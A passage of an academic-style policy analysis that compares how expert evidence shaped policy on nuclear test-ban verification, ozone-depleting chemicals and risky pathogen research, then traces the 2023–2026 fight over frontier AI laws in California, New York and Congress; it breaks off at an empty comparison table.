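Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, in a setting much like the professional forums that the framework's founders recommended. Although they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, they agreed on a network of at least 160 land stations. They expected it to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). American tests that October suggested that the network would identify 90 percent only for events as strong as about 20 kilotons.

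A second group of experts met in late 1959 to discuss the new data and failed to agree. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. They argued over the quality of an American seismograph, over which stations' readings to leave out, and over how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground. On the last question, each side fitted a formula to the data, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosion's yield in kilotons:

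American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists derived decades later from many more explosions. Definitions of magnitude have varied, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Source of the formula | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | Magnitude of a 10-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.65 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.87 |
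| Later data, Nevada | 3.92 | 4.73 |
| Later data, main Soviet test site | 4.45 | 5.20 |

The two sides disagreed most about small explosions, for which they had the least evidence. Half a point of magnitude makes a large difference to the number of earthquakes as strong as a small test, because weak earthquakes are common. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

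The signal from a one-kiloton test in Nevada was almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. But the Americans wanted to detect tests in the Soviet Union, and the main Soviet test site turned out to produce stronger signals than even the Soviet scientists had estimated. Nobody could have measured this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

The scientists were not simply following orders. Barth found no instructions to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Bethe helped to present an American theory that a bomb exploded in a large cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, even though he wanted a ban and the theory made one harder to defend. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory in principle but doubted that anyone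 could use it, while Barth reports that they dismissed it as speculation.

Politicians had other uses for the evidence. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting where senior officials heard about the new seismic data and discussed how a collapse of the talks would look. One view was that failing over controls would look far better than failing over the link to wider disarmament.

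It also mattered which scientists influenced the president. In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* (2006), Greene concludes that President Eisenhower strongly wanted a ban. In the article *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite* (2015), Greene argues that a small group in the administration monopolised the technical conclusions and held him back.

### Seven inspections or three

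The governments spent much of the next three years arguing over how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. In a letter of February 1963, the American negotiator explained that the West wanted one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists had estimated 60 such tremors a year, which implied 12 inspections, while the higher American estimates implied up to 20.

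American research then improved the instruments and showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than seismologists had thought. In 1962 American instruments also detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away. Time reported that this detection supported the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who reportedly favoured doing without monitoring posts on Soviet soil. The West lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections in late 1962 and to seven in early 1963. Dean attributed part of the first reduction to the research, so that reduction seems to reflect, at least partly, learning about a secondary belief.

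The Soviet position changed for a different reason. Khrushchev refused all inspections in late 1961, but in December 1962 he offered two or three a year. A note in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) quotes his explanation that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to a quota only as a concession to reach a settlement.

By then the West was asking for more inspections than its own rule implied. Richards and Zavales report that the new American data implied only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. One inspection for every five tremors would have come to two or three a year, which was what Khrushchev had offered. The West had some grounds for asking for more, because it had given up an earlier proposal to exempt tests below magnitude 4.75, and smaller explosions are harder to identify. Dean also argued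 that the West would always have to keep one inspection in reserve, so a quota of two or three would really amount to one.

A misunderstanding also hurt the talks. Khrushchev believed that Dean had already hinted at two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had never gone below eight. If Khrushchev was sincere, he thought he had met the American figure and the Americans had then raised it. The two sides had not even agreed on what an inspection would involve. The American delegate quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?", according to a record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament.

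In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between seven inspections and three "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), suggested spreading a quota over several years. The two sides never agreed on a number. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal and required no inspections.

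The text was almost the same as a Western draft that the Soviet Union had rejected a year earlier, and no seismological finding explains why the Soviet Union now agreed. Barth points to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, as do Richards and Zavales. Fallout had also risen sharply after the large test series of 1961 and 1962. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and apparently could not have won them for a complete ban, even if the two countries had agreed on a number of inspections.

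Kennedy also had to bargain at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep up a large program of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its monitoring. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

After the treaty, fallout dropped sharply, but countries kept developing nuclear weapons. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The treaty may have made a complete ban harder to achieve, because it reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public.

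Those tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero. Yet governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Better monitoring had largely resolved the technical objection, but others remained, including the military's wish to keep testing new designs.

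### Experts and the limits on missile defence

Arms-control experts had more success with missile defence. In the 1960s American strategists argued that a shield against missiles could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's shield and might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Soviet leaders at first found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, but in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two small defensive sites.

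Adler credits an American "epistemic community" with a key part in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to the journal issue containing Adler's article, defines the term as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and shared beliefs about cause and effect. In Adler's account, the experts first won over American officials, and the idea then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists. Although the network looked more united from outside, Adler describes it as several factions with common ground against their rivals, which makes it resemble an advocacy coalition.

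This would be an impressive case of learning by the framework's standards, because the belief that defences are dangerous applies to the whole subsystem. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the United States seemed likely to build better ones. Soviet leaders may have accepted the American theory or simply wanted to stop a race they expected to lose. The theory did not win lasting agreement in the United States either. President Reagan revived the idea of a missile shield in 1983, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

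### Ozone and the search for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups and, for much of the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted controls. CFC producers, led by the American company DuPont, opposed controls, as did many of the firms that bought CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the European Community, home to several large producers, resisted similar measures.

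The coalitions disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy and whether anything could replace them at a reasonable cost. For several years the evidence seemed to favour the producers. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that constant emissions would eventually reduce ozone by about 16 percent. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes by then.

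Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for the change that followed to an international scientific assessment published in 1986. About 150 scientists took part, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's work. The assessment also found that ozone losses would be much larger if emissions kept growing, as they had begun to do again.

In September 1986 the main American industry association said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFCs. DuPont added that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The feasibility of substitutes therefore depended partly on whether governments intended to require them, and a company could truthfully say that none were available while helping to prevent their development.

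A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still in dispute and the negotiators did not base the cuts on the hole. The discovery may still have made the public and politicians more willing to act.

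Other scholars attribute the industry's change of position to commercial interest. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont stood to gain from regulation. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue, many firms could make them, and substitutes would sell at much higher prices. DuPont also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone, because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which had to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. An international treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors.

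Commercial interest explains why DuPont could afford to change its position, but it explains the timing less well, because DuPont had much the same interests in 1985, when it still opposed controls. The events of March 1988 are a better test of this explanation. Early that month, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

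Even this test does not fully isolate the effect of the new evidence, because the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March, the day before the panel reported, making a market for substitutes much more certain. Still, the protocol required only a 50 percent cut and DuPont now promised to stop altogether, so the new evidence probably mattered.

The firms that bought CFCs had less to gain, since they had to redesign their products. Parson stresses the technical panels that governments set up under the protocol, where engineers from these firms worked out which uses of CFCs they could give up. The engineers needed answers before the deadlines, and they could test a new cleaning method on a production line within months. The panels' reports showed that CFCs could be cut much faster than the negotiators of 1987 had assumed. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries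 by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

In this case, a modest rule gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, what they found changed their beliefs about feasibility, and governments then tightened the rule. The framework's founders described a different order, in which learning comes first and policy change follows. Nobody had to give up their general views about markets or regulation. Many of the same companies kept selling refrigerants, including some strong greenhouse gases that governments later had to restrict too.

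### Pathogen research from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

Some experiments make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous in order to learn how they might evolve or how to resist them. Officials often call this gain-of-function research. Scientists have publicly disagreed about it since late 2011, when news emerged that two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), some researchers thought the US government had been too lax and wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments. Others feared that strict rules would stifle valuable research without making anyone safer.

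Both sides want to prevent pandemics, but they disagree about which experiments need outside review, how likely an accident is, and how much the results help. Many scholars would call these secondary beliefs, though a dispute over a general ban probably belongs to the policy core.

The first funding rules followed in 2013. According to Malakoff and Enserink (2013), *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, the rules pleased many people but not some of those who wanted tougher oversight. In 2014 several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to anthrax, renewed concern. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and two other respiratory viruses, and ordered a formal assessment of their risks and benefits.

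The assessment was the main attempt to settle the dispute by evidence. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, produced a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. Reliable data on laboratory accidents were scarce, so the firm could not estimate the absolute risk of a pandemic with much confidence and mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of unaltered ones. A federal advisory board then concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. The Obama White House issued guidance along these lines in its last days, in January 2017. That December, the Trump administration implemented the guidance and ended the pause. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

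The government changed hands during this process, but the policy stayed almost the same. The review seems to have produced a workable procedure for case-by-case decisions that officials of both parties could accept, but it did not bring the two camps together.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the debate more consequential, as politicians asked whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2022 the same advisory board drafted broader rules. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that Lipsitch thought the draft did not go far enough. The Biden administration announced its policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy would subject more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Many scientists had objected to that proposal,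 so bargaining may well have affected the final policy.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The administration missed that deadline by almost a year.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the earlier rules and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Studies that might qualify as such need a recommendation from a single new review body, which draws on specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays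 in force until that guidance and the review body are in place. The policy does not ban privately funded research. Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

Belief change is a poor explanation for the shift in 2025. In the preceding year, no new evidence about laboratory risk appeared that could account for replacing case-by-case review with a ban. The CIA did say in January 2025, with low confidence, that Covid-19 was more likely to have a laboratory origin than a natural one, but it cited no new evidence. The change of government fits the timing much better. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the research, and in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its new director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as fulfilling a pledge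 from his confirmation hearing.

But a change of government does not fully explain the ban either, because the president who banned the research in his second term had ended the pause on it in his first. The pandemic, which came between the two decisions, may have changed some politicians' beliefs, and it certainly gave critics of the research powerful new allies. The available evidence is not enough to separate these two effects.

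The specialists seem to have changed their views very little. Wain-Hobson (2026) praised much of the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against the research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it.

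That uncertainty comes from the definitions. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of certain dangerous results and sends work that could "potentially" produce them to the review body. Someone still has to judge which experiments belong in which group, so the ban hasn't settled the old disagreement about individual experiments, and the review body will have to deal with it.

### Comparing the three cases

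| | Test ban | Ozone | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed belief | Whether instruments can identify small underground tests | How much ozone CFCs destroy, and whether substitutes are feasible | Which experiments are too risky to fund |
| Agreement before the main policy change | Partial | Substantial on the science, less on substitutes | Little |
| Main policy change | Treaty of 1963 | Protocol of 1987, then a phase-out | Funding ban of 2026 |
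| Most likely causes | Nuclear crisis, fallout and Senate votes | Scientific assessment, commercial interest and fear of national rules | Pandemic and change of government |
| What the change left out | Underground tests | Full cuts in developing countries, for about a decade | Privately funded research |

Of the three cases, evidence changed policy most on ozone. People could test remedies, although they could no more experiment with the ozone layer than with a nuclear war. An engineer, for example, could quickly find out whether a new solvent cleaned a circuit board. Seismologists could also improve their methods for monitoring nuclear tests once they had hundreds of explosions to study. Reviewers of pathogen research can't check their decisions in a similar way, because they rarely find out whether an experiment they stopped would have caused harm or prevented it. Coalitions facing a catastrophic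 risk may therefore change their beliefs about remedies and monitoring more easily than their beliefs about the risk itself.

The cases differ in too many other ways to prove this. In the ozone case, there were also few producers, the total cost was modest, and companies could eventually profit from the solution. Nuclear testing involved two rival governments and national defence. The pathogen dispute has so far mostly been about what one government will fund. Three cases with at least this many differences could support several explanations.

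The choice of cases may also mislead. Scholars return to the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and they have less reason to study disputes in which a scientific panel reported and nothing changed. The worst outcome did not occur on the feared scale in any of the three cases, unless Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Researchers who study only avoided disasters may overrate the policies that preceded them.

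The 1963 test ban treaty shows that opponents can agree on policy without settling a disputed fact, since the negotiators never settled how many inspections they needed. The decades after it show that settling the fact does not guarantee agreement. But one case can't show how often evidence changes policy on catastrophic risks. To estimate that, researchers would need to list disputes over such risks without knowing how each one ended.

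## The conflict over frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2026

The dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, took shape in 2023 and remains unresolved. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed none of the several bills before it.

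### Who is arguing, and their best arguments

People who stress catastrophe mainly fear that developers will lose control of a very capable system, or that someone will use one to make a weapon. Their best argument is that such a disaster may be impossible to undo, whereas a government can relax a rule that turns out too strict. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the California bill of that name, quotes a version of this argument from the International AI Safety Report. The report warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

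Some advocates care more about harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair rankings of job applicants and fake sexual images. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models responded to the pause letter by saying it drew attention away from exploited workers and the growing power of a few companies. These advocates think lawmakers should start with harms they can document, because they can identify the victims and check whether a rule helps them. They also argue that a debate about future machines suits companies that would rather not discuss their current conduct.

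Opponents of broad regulation argue that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. The passage that the Californian staff quoted also supports them, because it includes a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that planning for speculative misuse would take money away from preventing actual harm. Meta had raised similar objections to an earlier Californian bill. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Meta vice president wrote that the earlier bill relied on standards that did not exist and endangered the open-source models that startups use.

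The companies that build frontier models also argue that slowing down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, so a company can sincerely want strict rules for everyone and keep racing until it gets them. It can also want a single national rule instead of fifty state ones, but a company that only wanted to replace strong state laws with a weak federal one would make the same argument.

### Coalitions, or a young subsystem?

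The AI companies are too divided to form an advocacy coalition. In 2026 two campaign networks fought over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, which Anthropic had helped fund, backed Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future, whose main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to defeat him. Bores lost the primary. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, puts the spending for Bores at $19 million.

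People who stress catastrophic risks from AI coordinate, but many of their allies do not share their beliefs. Leicht describes an "almost impossibly broad" alliance that formed in Washington in 2025 to protect state AI laws. It included child safety groups, labour unions and populists from both parties. Most joined for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI.

The subsystem also still looks new in some ways. The main American dispute since 2025 has been over whether states or Congress should regulate AI, and such uncertainty about authority is typical of nascent subsystems. In other ways it is maturing, since several states now have laws and the rival groups have specialised staff and large campaign funds. But less than four years have passed since the pause letter, well short of the decade used in the framework. It is therefore safer to call these groups "groupings" than "coalitions",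 although some of them may be turning into coalitions.

European evidence suggests that sorting people by the kind of organisation they work for can mislead. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, analysed 326 position papers that organisations sent to the European Commission during its 2020 consultation on AI. Lake used fixed rules to pick out sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9 percent of the total, and grouped the papers into six clusters by the themes they emphasised. Campaign groups wrote about 44 percent of the papers in the cluster that stressed rights, and companies and business associations wrote about 70 percent of those in the industry cluster. But the largest cluster mixed papers from companies, universities, campaign groups and public authorities. These organisations took regulation for granted and argued about standards,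 certification and oversight.

Lake measured what organisations wrote at a single time, not whether they worked together, so Lake calls the clusters analytical groupings rather than alliances. Lake also chose the number of clusters, although five gave nearly the same results as six. The thesis supports the framework's claim that beliefs cut across types of organisation, but it can't show that coalitions existed.

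### Agreement between the two camps of critics

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term risks should agree on policies without agreeing on reasons. They borrowed Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, and argued that it fits when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. The forecasters' debates on AI risk suggest that this disagreement is hard to resolve.

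Stix and Maas suggested, for example, that both camps might want researchers to think harder before publishing work that others could misuse, one because of fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other because of more powerful systems to come. Both might also support limits on military AI, or measures against disinformation. They thought policymakers would see a divided community as a set of interest groups, and that the chance to influence AI policy might not last.

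They also saw dangers in their proposal. An agreement of this kind may break down over a new question that nobody can predict. Its principles may be too vague to change anything. And if the two camps stop arguing too early, they may miss a policy that both would have preferred.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, drew support from groups with different concerns. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists 48 supporting organisations, including the Existential Risk Observatory, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Oakland Privacy, the state's federation of labour unions, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The law's duty to publish safety plans and report accidents is useful to all of them. But the list doesn't show how much each group cared about the law, since adding a name takes little effort.

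### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was a second attempt, after a much stricter bill, SB 1047, that State Senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading.

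Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). It recommended more disclosure, accident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessments, but did not endorse any bill.

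Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first was meant only to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July he added duties for developers, drawing on the report. The table compares the two bills, using the texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the two legislative analyses.

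| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in committee, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
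| Money at stake | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost (30% for repeat violations) | A penalty, with the amount left open | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and implement it | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life or of serious injury |
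| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| New oversight board | Yes | No | No |

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those proposed in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $500 million of computing could have faced a penalty of up to $50 million, plus damages, for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the same developer would pay at most $1 million. SB 53 also applies its full duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of what such a company takes in each year.

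Some surviving provisions also became narrower. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Its whistleblower protections no longer cover contractors, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often rely on contractors for safety testing. The privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls SB 53 a "pared down" SB 1047.

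The final votes were 45 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### Learning, concession or veto

Several people and organisations changed their positions between the two bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing the bill, and endorsed SB 53 a year later. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly criticised SB 1047 before co-leading the expert group. Wiener dropped liability, audits and the shutdown duty from SB 53.

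The audits are the best evidence of what happened. The expert group had recommended outside assessment, so in July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly audits, delayed until 2030 to give a profession of AI auditors time to develop. Amendments on 5 September removed them. The group had supported both incident reporting and outside checks, so if expert advice had decided what stayed in the bill, the audits should have survived along with the incident reports. Legislators could have accepted the case for outside assessment but doubted that it should take the form of yearly audits, which the group had not specified. However, there is no sign that anyone learned anything new about audits between July and September.

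The legislature also left itself little time to learn. Because of the amendments, the privacy committee had to hear the bill again on 11 September, the day before the final votes. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that the chair gave two witnesses on each side two minutes each.

Wiener seems to have dropped liability as a concession. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message announcing his July amendments with the words "No liability". People who change their minds about a policy usually explain why, but this reads like reassurance to opponents. The message was probably also meant for Newsom, who could block the bill again. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that Newsom would find it hard to reject a bill that drew on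 his own experts and left out SB 1047's most controversial provision.

The concessions did not win over the industry associations. The 9 September bill analysis still listed eight business groups as opponents, even though the audits had been removed. That list may be out of date, because the analysis also includes a letter in which the Chamber of Progress objects to a $100 million threshold that was no longer in the bill.

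Learning probably played some part as well. The incident reports, the disclosure of danger thresholds and the yearly public summaries all follow the group's advice closely, and no bargain required them. The group may also have persuaded Newsom that the evidence of severe risk was growing. But he had already accepted the need for safety rules in his veto message, so he had less to change his mind about than his two decisions suggest. Companies did not need to change their views much either. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory.

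On balance, the threat of a second veto explains most of what legislators dropped between the two bills, and expert advice explains a good part of what SB 53 contains. Lake infers from the EU's AI Act that claims survive if lawyers can turn them into enforceable duties, but this doesn't fit California, where legislators removed the audits and the shutdown duty even though both were already in precise legal form. Lake compared the Commission's 2020 white paper with the Act of 2024 and found that similarity to the official text fell least for the cluster concerned with standards and oversight, and most for the industry and innovation clusters. Some of this result was bound to appear, because any law contains more about procedure than a white paper does.

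### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added an oversight office within its financial regulator.

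Both governors thus pushed ambitious bills towards much the same law. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, so Hochul could bargain over the text at the last moment. Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood, which is one reason California needed an extra year. New York may also have learned from California's example, but a governor who simply wanted less conflict with companies would have copied SB 53 too, because they had asked for uniform rules.

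### The bargain over state laws

Once states had begun to legislate on AI, companies asked Congress to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI rules, with no safety rules to replace them. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support after child safety groups and others objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

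Senators agreed much less than that vote suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, but he had not abandoned preemption.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It would have given large frontier developers binding federal duties, apparently modelled on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. It would not have affected state laws on how people use AI or general laws on matters such as civil rights.

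The Business Software Alliance, which had opposed SB 53, supported the draft. It may have come to see such duties as reasonable, or it may have accepted them in exchange for preemption. Its position on a bill with the same duties but no preemption would help show which explanation is right.

Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and other groups objected to the draft at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading AI safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who openly favored the draft, complains that they ignored its safety measures and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

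### Why safety advocates refused

Leicht gives two reasons for the refusal. The safety groups expected a better deal later because the public was growing more worried about AI. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, and most of its members would never trade state laws for rules on frontier AI alone.

An invented example shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 30, the draft at 50, and a stronger federal law without preemption at 80. If the chance of getting the stronger law is *q*, refusing the draft is worth

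30(1 − *q*) + 80*q* = 30 + 50*q*

Refusing is better than accepting if *q* is above 40 percent. If a year's delay also subtracts 10, because companies release more dangerous models in the meantime, *q* has to be above 60 percent. So the people who think a catastrophe is near have the most reason to accept an early deal. For a union that values the draft at only 20, refusing is better at any value of *q*.

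The draft would have affected the allies unequally. According to Trahan's office, it would have overridden several Californian laws, including one that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and parts of another on labelling AI-made content (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those laws were more useful to people who stress present harms than to people who fear loss of control. The frontier safety laws, by contrast, would have become federal ones. One part of the alliance would have lost while the other gained, which is the kind of unfairness that Schlager expected to break coalitions up.

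Allies who agree on a policy for different reasons can easily oppose a bill together, since each needs only one objection, but they find it much harder to accept a compromise, because they disagree about what they could give up. This weakness in Stix and Maas's proposal was not apparent from SB 53.

Leicht's remedy is a wider range of safety organisations, so that some could support a deal that others reject. Leicht also gives the opposing case, that Democrats will write the technology laws and that no Democrat can win a majority against labour, child safety groups and public opinion. If so, a safety group that broke with the alliance would lose the votes it needs, even though it would gain a reputation for independence.

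### Three bills in December 2026

The refusal looked better by the end of the year. Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills, partly because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. In July they put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By December there were three serious proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

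Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to check companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

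| | State laws | Federal safety rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
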